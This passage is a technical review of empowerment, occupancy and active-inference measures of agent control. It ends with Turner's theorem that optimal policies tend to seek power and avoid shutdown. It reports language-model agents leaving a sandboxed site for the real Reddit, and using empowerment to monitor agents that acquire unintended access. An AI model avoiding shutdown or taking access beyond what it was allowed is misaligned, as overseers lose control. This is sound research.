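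Salge and colleagues show that the alternative of rounding can create false differences in empowerment. Suppose an agent moves 0.2 units at a time along a featureless line, and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent will seem to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single move from 1.5 can take it to a position that rounds to either 1 or 2, whereas any single move from 1.0 ends at a position that rounds to 1.

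Jung and colleagues instead added bell-curve noise to the outcomes and estimated the capacity from 200 random samples per sequence. This copes with complicated motion but is too slow for a robot that has to decide in real time. A faster method assumes that, close to the present state, actions have a linear effect:

S′ = TA + Z

T is a matrix that gives the effect of each motor setting on each sensor reading, and Z is bell-curve, or Gaussian, noise. A standard factorisation of T splits the problem into separate channels, each with its own gain. If channel i has gain gᵢ and receives power Pᵢ, the capacity is

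C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

The limit P on total power is necessary because an agent with unlimited strength could drown out any noise.

Water-filling finds the best division of power between channels. It works like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, which fills the deepest part first. Suppose two channels have gains of 4 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger channel, which gives a capacity of ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. After that, a little extra power adds the same capacity in either channel, so the method splits the rest equally. With 2.75 units in total, the channels receive 1.75 and 1, and the capacity is 2 bits.

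When nobody can write down T, a neural network can learn to estimate control from experience. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A|s) − H(A|S′, s), the variety of the actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains for someone who has seen the result. Belikov explains how to train a network q to guess which action turned state s into state s′, and then to reward the agent with

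r = log₂ q(a|s, s′) − log₂ π(a|s)

where π is the agent's policy. On the icy floor, π is ½ for each direction. A network that has learned the true odds gives a probability of 0.9 to the direction that matches the landing place, and the average reward comes to 0.53 bits, the correct answer. An overconfident network that gives it 0.99 yields only 0.32 bits. Errors in the network can only lower the average, so the method is called a variational lower bound. The estimate also falls short of the capacity if the policy does not use the best mix of actions.

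Text raises a further difficulty because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) addresses this with a program called EELMA, which learns to turn each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. EELMA then trains two scorers to pick out the observation that actually came later from a set that includes observations from other runs. One scorer uses only the present observation, while the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action affects what follows.

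In two small text games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values directly, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. When they reworded the observations in one game, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counted each wording as a separate state. However, EELMA's estimates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds on the true values, and some are negative, which the true values never are.

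### Plans made in advance and plans that react

Most of these calculations are open-loop: the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions before it starts. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can depend on what the agent observes after earlier ones. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, though they cite an example in which feedback increases empowerment. The difference ought to matter most where small disturbances build up, as they do when riding a bicycle.

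Closed-loop estimates of empowerment can wrongly count copying as control. Belikov imagines a dealer who turns up random cards and leaves them in a stack, while a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, all ten of the robot's moves can be read from the stack. A careless estimate of the robot's empowerment would be 10 bits, although the robot has influenced nothing. One remedy is to count only the variety in the robot's actions that its observations do not determine, which here is zero.

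### Boxes, mazes and evolving sensors

The 2005 experiments mapped empowerment but did not have agents move around by following the maps. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put, and calculated its five-step empowerment. On an empty grid, the agent could reach 61 cells from any starting point, giving it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box that it could not move blocked some of its paths and lowered its empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it could push raised its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could finish in the same cell with the box in different places. When the researchers removed the box's position from the agent's sensor, empowerment was the same everywhere around the pushable box, because the agent could still push the box but could no longer sense where it ended up.

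In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, where an agent could reach 11 cells in five steps, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short routes to the rest of the maze, so looking only five steps ahead roughly identified the maze's centre. Salge and colleagues caution that this works only when distant parts of the world resemble nearby ones. Adding a predator would also change the cells' empowerment, if the designer treats death as a state with zero empowerment because every action has the same effect.

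In their other 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues evolved an agent's sensor to maximise four-step empowerment. A source in the middle of a grid gave off a signal that faded with distance, and the sensor reported which of several sampling points received the strongest signal. The evolutionary search changed where these points were placed. For agents fairly close to the source, the points clustered around it and the sensor gave a rough position. For agents far away, the sensor gave only a direction.

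This fits the hypothesis that evolution matches a creature's senses to what it can affect, but the support is weak because the search selected for empowerment directly. As a better test, Salge and colleagues suggest evolving creatures for some other purpose and seeing whether their empowerment rises.

### Poles, bicycles and drones

Jung and colleagues built agents that acted to maximise their empowerment. One controlled a pole whose motor was too weak to lift it in a single swing. With no reward, and looking three decisions ahead, the agent rocked the pole back and forth to build up speed, raised it and kept it balanced. Its movements were nearly the same as those of an optimal controller explicitly programmed to raise the pole as fast as possible.

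A greedy agent in a maze may get stuck at a local maximum of empowerment, because it can stay in one place indefinitely. Salge and colleagues point out that a swinging pole cannot stop so easily. Its momentum carries it through states of lower empowerment to states of higher empowerment.

The bicycle agent could shift its weight to either side, turn the handlebar either way or do nothing. Jung and colleagues treated a lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, after which no action had any effect. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans, and many of its failures were falls that no rider could have prevented.

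Their hardest task was the acrobot, a two-part robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and held it, but one of its three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had derived for that position. The agent therefore did not work out how to balance, though reaching the handstand was still an achievement because the controller was useless far from that position.

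For each task, the researchers had to set the horizon, the length of a step and the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little noise every outcome looks distinct, and with too much the agent cannot tell its actions apart. They used the same formula for all three tasks, but still had to make some of the task-by-task adjustments that empowerment was meant to avoid.

A more recent method makes empowerment one part of an ordinary reward. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, worked with vehicles whose motion is fully predictable, for which they define empowerment as the logarithm of the volume of space that the vehicle can reach within a time T without a collision. Two drones in the same place can have different scores, because one that is flying fast toward a wall has fewer safe futures. The program samples possible flights from the present state and estimates the volume from where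 they end. The reward is

r = r_d × log(c × V)

where r_d rewards being near the target, V is the safely reachable volume, and a smaller value of the coefficient c makes the drone more cautious.

On 100 simulated maps, the most cautious drone reached its target 99% of the time, compared with 82% for a drone that had only the navigation reward. It was slower, taking 7.63 seconds on average to clear the obstacle, against 6.56. A drone with a middle setting spent 72% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle. This is the clearest practical benefit among these experiments, but the comparison was easy because the ordinary drone learned about danger only when a crash ended its run, and Daubt and Redder did not test their method against others designed for safety. The drone also still needed the navigation reward to give it a target, since a drone that maximised only V would look for the most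 open space.

### How the horizon and the agent's strength change the ranking

Jung and colleagues give an example in which looking one step further ahead changes which of two states has higher empowerment. They express empowerment as an effective number of outcomes, calculated as 2 to the power of its value in bits. Looking one step ahead, the agent has 1.71 effective outcomes in state 1, where the results of its two actions overlap, and 2 in state 2, where they are distinct. Looking two steps ahead, it has 2.17 in state 1 and still 2 in state 2, from which many action sequences lead to a dead end. The agent therefore prefers state 2 with a one-step horizon and state 1 with a two-step horizon. With a five-step horizon, the two states are almost equal, at 2.02 for state 1 and 2 for state 2.

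Longer horizons are not always better. An agent that looked 100 steps ahead in the 2005 maze could reach every cell from any other, so all 100 cells would have the same empowerment and the agent would have no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than any other. With too long a horizon, every sampled flight of Daubt and Redder's drones could end in a crash, leaving no safe volume. Daubt and Redder set the horizon to the time a drone needed to stop from full speed.

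A stronger motor can also reverse which of two states has more empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a gain of 4, and another has two channels with gains of 2 each. With 0.75 units of power, the first state has a capacity of 1 bit and the second has 0.81 bits. With 3.75 units, the first has 2 bits and the second has 2.25 bits. Salge and colleagues found this effect in a simulated pendulum. At low power the agent swung it upright, but at some higher power settings it left the pendulum hanging. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to any position, so the agent gains little from balancing it.

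An empowerment figure therefore means little without the settings used to calculate it. Takahashi and Hayashi, who want to compare machines by their empowerment per joule, ask for the horizon, the noise, the level of detail and the method of counting energy to be reported.

### Mirrors, echoes and other easy sources of control

The 2005 definition counts only the effects an agent can sense, so an agent can also achieve high empowerment by controlling little more than its own view. For example, a robot whose camera cannot see its arms sees the same thing when it faces a blank wall, whatever its arms do. In front of a mirror, each pose produces a different picture, so the robot's empowerment rises even though it has no more influence over the room.

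A program that works through text can do the same with a command that prints back whatever it types. If it can type any twelve letters, it has more than 56 bits of empowerment. A program that could put a power station into any of a thousand distinguishable conditions would have only about 10 bits.

Later researchers often replace observations with states of the world, which removes many such cases because an echoed word changes little beyond the screen. But the designer must then decide which features of the world belong to the state, and an agent can still settle on trivial behaviour. Belikov describes one agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings and another that fills a notebook with random symbols. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this and proposes, for future experiments, giving it a limited supply of energy so that it would have to leave the switch or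 notebook to recharge.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song and colleagues found something close to the echo when they measured language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. These agents were pursuing ordinary tasks and were not trying to maximise empowerment. The researchers wanted to know whether effective empowerment, the influence an agent exerts under the policy it actually follows, could measure general ability without task scores.

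In simple games, empowerment tracked task performance quite well. When an agent that moved boxes around a grid did not reason step by step before acting, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 bits, and its task performance fell too. On three kinds of simulated website, empowerment rose with task reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. It did not on a shopping site, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Across all the websites, the correlation was only 0.39.

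High effective empowerment can be a sign of skill or of activity irrelevant to the task. In a test of airline customer service, larger models had more empowerment and did better. In a similar retail test, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, smaller models had more empowerment. They made up many different invalid commands, and the system returned a different error message for each, which EELMA counted as influence over the environment. Another model did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit but still had high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it went to outside websites, including the real Reddit.

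### Passwords the agent does not know

Channel capacity also includes action sequences that the agent could never work out. Suppose a computer is locked with a password of eight lower-case letters, one of roughly 209 billion possibilities, and a user who gets in can bring about a thousand different results. With a long enough horizon, the open-loop calculation includes the correct password and everything the user could do after entering it, so a stranger has the same 10 bits of empowerment as the owner. By the same reasoning, anyone with an internet connection has control over other people's bank accounts, because some sequence of keystrokes would empty them.

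Calculating empowerment from the agent's own knowledge solves part of the problem. If the stranger's model treats every password as equally likely to work, no password stands out, and the capacity falls almost to zero. Salge and colleagues note that, in general, an agent that can tell fewer situations apart has the same empowerment or less. But using the agent's own knowledge doesn't help when the agent has the information and cannot do the computation. A lock might open only for someone who enters the factors of a huge number shown on its display. The number determines its factors, so a complete model of the lock includes the right entry, even if no machine could find it in time.

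Effective empowerment avoids both difficulties because it depends on what the agent actually does. A stranger who types random letters has less than a billionth of a bit of effective empowerment. Song and colleagues tested a realistic version by removing the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and failed without that memory.

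Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.09. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access. The moment when the agent gained access could be identified from the scores, though nobody had labelled it as important, and Song and colleagues suggest using them to monitor agents that acquire more access than anyone intended. But effective empowerment reflects only the access an agent uses, so having a valid password doesn't raise an agent's score if it never types it.

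## When do entropy and empowerment recommend different actions?

Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter one of two rooms, each of which offers four actions. In room A, each action leads to a different outcome. In room B, every action leads to one of the same eight outcomes, all equally likely. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, outcome entropy is 2 bits in room A and 3 bits in room B. Empowerment is 2 bits in room A but zero in room B, where the choice of action doesn't affect the probability of any outcome. An agent that maximises outcome entropy therefore enters room B, and one that maximises empowerment enters room A.

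Entropy and empowerment recommend different actions because of noise, which adds to outcome entropy without giving the agent any control. Without noise, the two goals agree, provided the entropy maximiser can randomise its actions however it likes. Daubt and Redder point out that the goals also agree when there is a little noise that is equally strong everywhere. Empowerment is then outcome entropy minus a constant, so both goals rank states in the same order. They conflict only if some places are noisier than others, as is the case in most real environments.

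### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety both in what an agent does and in what happens to it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, offer it as a reversal of the usual view that animals move about in order to get rewards such as food. In their account, animals eat in order to keep moving about. The agent tries to "occupy" as many paths of actions and states as it can, and its return is

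R = Σₜ γᵗ [ −α log₂ π(aₜ|sₜ) − β log₂ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first term rewards the agent for taking an action it rarely takes in that state. The second rewards it for a result that was unlikely given the action. An action with probability 1/4 earns 2 bits, and one with probability 1/32 earns 5. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and γ is the discount factor. On average, each step is worth α times the entropy of the agent's actions plus β times the entropy of their results.

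With α = 1, which of the two rooms the agent enters depends on β. If β = 0, only the actions count, so both rooms score 2 bits and the agent is indifferent. If β = 1, room A still scores 2 bits but room B scores 2 + 3 = 5, so the agent enters room B. If β = −1, the agent enters room A, which still scores 2 bits, because unpredictability now lowers room B's score to 2 − 3 = −1.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues normally keep β at zero or above, but they suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues present several theories of motivation as variations on this formula. They include causal entropic forces by using the entropy of the final state, although Wissner-Gross and Freer defined the entropy over whole paths. The approximation to empowerment is also loose. If an agent has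 a hundred buttons that all do the same thing, its empowerment is zero, but pressing them at random scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, under the formula with β = −1.

Entropy adds up along a path, so the value of a state can be written in terms of the values of the states that might follow it:

V(s) = max over π of Σₐ π(a|s) [ −α log₂ π(a|s) + β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The last sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can start with a guess for every state and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this always leads to the same answer. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

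2 to the power [ β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / α

Suppose a room always offers four safe actions that keep the agent inside it. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the agent earns 2 bits at every step, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. At a ledge beside the room, the agent can either step back inside or step off and die. Stepping back is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits and stepping off is worth nothing, so the agent steps back with odds of 2¹⁸ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1.

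Death has a value of zero because it is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. A dead agent has a single action, "stay", with a single result, so both entropies are zero at every later step. No state can have a negative value when β is zero or positive, so the agent avoids death without any instruction to survive. The formula only makes moves into absorbing states rare, since every available action keeps some probability, although Moreno-Bote and colleagues say that the principle explicitly excludes such moves.

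The result also depends on the designer removing the dead agent's other actions. If a dead agent could still press nine useless buttons, it would receive log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per step, and death would score higher than the room with four safe actions. Empowerment does not depend on this, because buttons that change nothing give the agent no control.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also proved that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions: rare moves count for more than common ones, the measure varies smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path equals the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Mutual information fails the last condition, which is why one-step empowerment scores can miss control that an agent has only over several steps. The theorem is a good reason to measure occupancy by entropy, but it doesn't show that an agent should want occupancy.

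### What occupancy-seeking agents do

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulations, mostly with β = 0, so only variety of action counted. In one, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with 25 cells and food in one corner. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. The agent roamed all four rooms and, unless the food was very meagre, visited every cell. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to food.

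For comparison, the preprint *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) tested a reward-seeking agent that earned a point for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. This agent acted at random 45% of the time, a rate chosen to match the first agent's survival, but still spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved purely at random died before it had seen much of the rooms.

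In another simulation, an occupancy-seeking mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. It often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran for the food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive used the same trick, but went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In the cart-and-pole task, causal entropic forces and empowerment both hold the pole upright, whereas the occupancy-seeking cart kept swinging it from side to side without reaching the 36 degrees of tilt that counted as death. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward.

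When every move in one of the four rooms was random, agents with a higher β spent more time there. Agents with a γ closer to 1 spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from a room where their actions had no predictable effect. An occupancy-seeking agent can therefore avoid room B if going in would leave it sufficiently worse off later.

In one experiment, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1. In the second case the agent used the lever less, accepting less variety in its own actions in exchange for more variety in the pet's position. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism, but that overstates it, because the agent would have done the same for a ball that bounced about at random.

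The principle predicts that real animals should keep varying their behaviour wherever variety is safe, whereas a reward maximiser that has finished learning can do equally well with a fixed routine. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues cite male birds that have mastered their song but sing it more variably alone than when courting, and mice that still make occasional random choices after long training. Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. These observations count against the simple view that animals maximise food, but occupancy isn't the only explanation for them. Rats could also explore a maze out of curiosity, and a bird singing alone may be practising.

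### Does an empowerment maximiser always settle down?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent that maximises it finds a good state and stays there, while the maximum occupancy principle rewards actually moving around. In their four-room environment, an empowerment maximiser went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, had already reported the same pattern in a grid world and a cart-pole system.

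The contrast holds for the version they tested, in which the agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest potential empowerment, but not for effective empowerment, which depends on the actions the agent actually takes. Belikov describes the reward log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s), where q is the probability a network assigns to the action given the states before and after it. If every action has a different result, a trained network assigns probability 1 to the action taken, so the first term is zero. The reward is then −log₂ π(a|s), which is the occupancy reward with α = 1 and β = 0. In such a world, an agent that maximises the discounted total of its effective empowerment behaves the same way as an occupancy maximiser and has to keep moving.

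The two rewards differ when several actions have the same result. Effective empowerment gives no reward for choosing among nine useless buttons, because an observer cannot tell from the result which one the agent pressed. Effective empowerment may therefore be the better goal, since it rewards only movements that make a difference.

The agents also looked ahead by different amounts. The empowerment maximiser in the four rooms considered five steps. The occupancy maximiser had a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. This longer horizon, rather than the agent's goal, may explain some of its wider travel.

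Occupancy maximisers can get stuck as well. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a gambler who finds a roulette table with a vast number of possible bets and plays for ever, because choosing among the bets provides so much variety. Rewarding variety at each step keeps an agent active, but the agent may still stay in one place.

### Active inference

Active inference looks like the opposite of entropy-seeking, because its agents try to avoid surprise. It comes from the free energy principle, a theory in neuroscience on which living things act to stay in the states they expect to be in, such as having a normal body temperature. The designer gives an agent a preferred distribution q over states, and the agent chooses actions whose likely results match it. When the agent can see the whole state, it minimises

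G(a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [ p(s′|s,a) / q(s′) ]

added up over future steps. This is the relative entropy between what the agent expects to happen and what it prefers. The usual objection is that such an agent would shut itself in a dark room with enough food and water, where nothing surprising could happen.

The formula favours entropy more than the objection suggests, because an agent that prefers many states equally scores better when its results are spread over them. Suppose it gives equal preference to all twelve outcomes in rooms A and B. Any action in A leads to one outcome, which scores log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. An action in B spreads over eight, which scores log₂(12/8) = 0.58 bits. Lower is better, so the agent enters the noisy room. If 90% of its preference is instead for one outcome in A, it enters A, because getting that outcome scores 0.15 bits and B scores 3.78. Active inference can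 therefore recommend the same action as either goal, depending on what the designer has made the agent prefer.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) treats active inference and the occupancy principle as two forms of entropy maximisation under a constraint. According to the summary of this argument in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), the two differ mainly in how they express the constraint that keeps the agent alive. Active inference states it explicitly as a preference, while the occupancy principle leaves it implicit in the absorbing states.

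But active inference has no term that rewards varied actions. A policy's score is an average of its actions' scores, and lower is better, so the agent does best by always taking the action with the lowest score. It acts randomly only if several actions tie for the lowest score. In the four rooms, even a tiny preference for food squares made the agent settle on one of them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also proved that in a world without noise, an active-inference agent that looks indefinitely far ahead and prefers all living states equally acts just like an agent rewarded for staying alive.

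### When the agent cannot see the food

In the simulations so far, the agent could see everything that mattered. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote hid part of the state. Their agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it had to visit a source to find out whether there was food. In the simpler of their two versions, each source had a 20% chance at each step of switching between full and empty.

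The agent has to act on a belief, which is the probability it assigns to each source being full. If it finds food and walks away, its belief that the source is full falls from 1 to 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three, and gradually approaches 0.5. The agent's value equation now covers every combination of position, energy and belief, so the agent can act differently in the same square depending on how long ago it checked each source. With β = 0, as in these simulations, learning about the food brings no reward in itself and matters only because it helps the agent stay alive and active. A positive β would also reward surprising changes in the agent's own beliefs.

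The occupancy agent explored when it had more than about 15 of its maximum 30 units of energy, and headed for food when it had less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with active-inference agents, which had a setting for how strictly they chose the best action. At the setting where the two kinds of agent had similar lifespans and similarly varied policies, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time standing on a food source. The active-inference agent made 3.8 trips per thousand steps and spent 41% of its time on a food source.

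The occupancy agent's travels shortened its life. It lived only as long as the loosely controlled active-inference agents, which were the shortest-lived. The most strictly controlled active-inference agents kept to one food source and survived for 4,883 steps on average, about nine times as long as the most loosely controlled ones. An agent that values staying alive only because it allows further movement will accept some risk of death for the sake of variety.

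A designer chooses the occupancy agent's discount factor, β and absorbing states, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say the agent has no parameter to tune. The researchers also chose the active-inference agents' penalty for dying. They used 100, although the agents' stated preferences implied 1,382. At the higher penalty these agents lived much longer and explored less, so the lower one, if anything, made the two approaches look more alike.

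The empowerment maximiser went to one food source and stayed nearby. We learn less about empowerment from the comparison, because this agent looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Looking ten steps ahead would have taken too much computation.

### Does minimising free energy preserve empowerment?

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that an active-inference agent doesn't need empowerment as a separate goal. Their co-authors include Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, and Polani. The paper distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world actually responds to the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the agent believes the world responds. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing, believing it works, may have plenty of subjective empowerment over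 the lights but has no objective empowerment. The two measures converge as the agent's beliefs become more accurate.

They argue that exploring makes an agent's beliefs more accurate, and an agent that understands its surroundings can choose among more outcomes. They illustrate this with a small T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can never leave.

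At the start, going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, it knows which arm leads to cheese and which to a shock. It can enter either arm or stay at the cue, so it has three options and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of empowerment. Inside either arm, its empowerment is zero. An active-inference agent visits the cue first because doing so resolves 1 bit of uncertainty, and this also raises its empowerment.

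The maze does not change, so the rise comes from the agent's knowledge. If the cheese is already on the left, then going left, going right and visiting the cue have three different results from the start, and an agent that knew the layout would have 1.585 bits at once. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works, so the example cannot show what happens to an agent that is confident in wrong ones. The agent also looked only one step ahead.

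The maze was built to make the effect visible. In a standard software version with 24 possible observations, every action produces a distinct set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent learns anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about. This would fix the problem but make empowerment depend on the agent's goals.

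Once the agent has learned where the cheese is, it goes to get it, and its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to zero. This is the most serious problem for the claim that minimising free energy preserves empowerment. An empowerment maximiser would have stayed at the cue. Minimising free energy led the agent to gain control when control helped it get what it preferred, and then to give that control up.

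### The entropy bonus in ordinary reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning programs also reward entropy, but they usually add it to a task reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(A|sₜ) ) ]

The entropy bonus encourages the agent to try different actions while it learns, but the task reward rₜ still determines what counts as success. Suppose an agent chooses once between a button that gives 2 points and one that gives 1, and entropy is measured in nats. With α = 1, it has a 73% chance of pressing the better button, and with α = 0.1 it is almost certain to press it. If neither button gives any points, it is equally likely to press either.

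Setting the task reward to zero turns this formula into the occupancy principle with β = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with a standard program of this type. They accept that the two approaches are mathematically the same in that case, but argue that food can attract an agent without being a reward. When they gave the agent in the four rooms a smaller energy store, it ate more often, much as an ordinary agent does when food counts for more in its reward. The designer had still supplied the energy store, the food and the rule that an agent without energy dies, and the researchers say that absorbing states, which an agent can't leave once it enters them, determine what the agent avoids.

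Some programs use a different bonus that penalises the agent for departing from a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the bonus is the entropy of the agent's actions minus the highest entropy possible in that state. The best score is then zero in every state, whether the agent has nine actions or only one, so the agent can score as well dead as alive. In the four rooms, an agent with this bonus and no task reward wandered at random and soon died.

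## Is keeping options open what intelligence is, or a by-product of having goals?

Intelligent agents often keep their options open, but researchers disagree about why. Wissner-Gross holds that intelligent behaviour follows from a drive toward future freedom of action. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, has replied that this is backwards, and that agents with goals gather options because options help them achieve those goals.

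In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross describes upright walking, tool use and cooperation as "side effects of a deeper dynamical process" aimed at maximising freedom. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, he gives the example of a robot holding a tool, which lets it change its surroundings in new ways and so reach more futures than it could empty-handed. On this account, the robot has a reason to keep the tool even if it has no job to do.

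On Turner's account, the robot keeps the tool because it has a job, or may have one later. The general idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. A destroyed machine can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips, so a machine with either goal has a reason to survive. Resources and information are also useful for many different goals.

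One of Wissner-Gross's examples fits Turner's account better than his own. He told io9 that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins". A program that counts wins has the goal of winning. A program that valued all future positions equally would not favour winning over losing, and would choose moves that prolong the game.

### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the mathematical case for Turner's reply. To see the main idea, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one final state, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. The agent stays forever in the final state it enters, and it cares only about the reward it will receive there at every step. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw the rewards of the four final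 states independently from the same distribution.

An agent can go left to one final state or right to any of three others. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four. The agent goes right in those cases even though it places no value on having options.

The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Suppose the reward on the left is 9 and the rewards on the right are 2, 5 and 1, so the agent goes left. If we swap the 9 with the 2, the agent goes right. This swap pairs each goal that favours the left with a different goal that favours the right, so the goals that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 6 send the agent left and 18 send it right.

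Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. They prove that within every orbit, at least as many goals favour the larger set of final outcomes as favour the smaller one, provided the larger set contains a "copy" of the smaller. It contains a copy if swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger set. This form of the theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer the right-hand path, because each path begins with a single next state.

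An agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so the theorem implies that most goals favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the best policy avoids immediate death, although few of these resemble the normal scoring. The theorem does not imply that agents avoid every state in which they could stop. For example, a robot may well cross the middle of a room, even though few goals would have it stay there forever.

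### POWER and empowerment

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The reward function R represents one possible goal, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward an agent with that goal could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect where it is. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, and E averages over the possible goals.

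If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n independent rewards averages n/(n + 1). The junction with three final states therefore has a POWER of 3/4, and the single final state on the left has a POWER of 1/2. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at the junction and zero in any final state. A final state still has some POWER because an agent stuck there may still get a high reward.

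Doubling the number of final states from 1,000 to 2,000 raises POWER only from 0.9990 to 0.9995, but adds one bit of empowerment. An agent with a typical goal of this kind would give up very little for the extra thousand states, whereas an empowerment maximiser values every doubling equally.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment requires choosing a fixed horizon, and that choice can be arbitrary. For example, a traveller starts at a central station, can visit either of two suburbs at each odd step, and must return to the station at each even step. The traveller's empowerment is 1 bit for odd horizons and zero for even ones, so it does not converge as the horizon grows.

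Empowerment can also fail to measure control over what happens along the way. Suppose a traveller can have lunch in one of two towns and dinner in one of two others. On one route, the choice of lunch town determines the dinner town, while on the other the traveller can choose each separately. Empowerment over lunch is 1 bit on both routes, and so is empowerment over dinner. If each meal's quality is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the best plan's average total quality is 1.33 on the flexible route and 1.23 on the other. POWER reflects this difference. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could also reflect it if it counted whole trajectories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later did.

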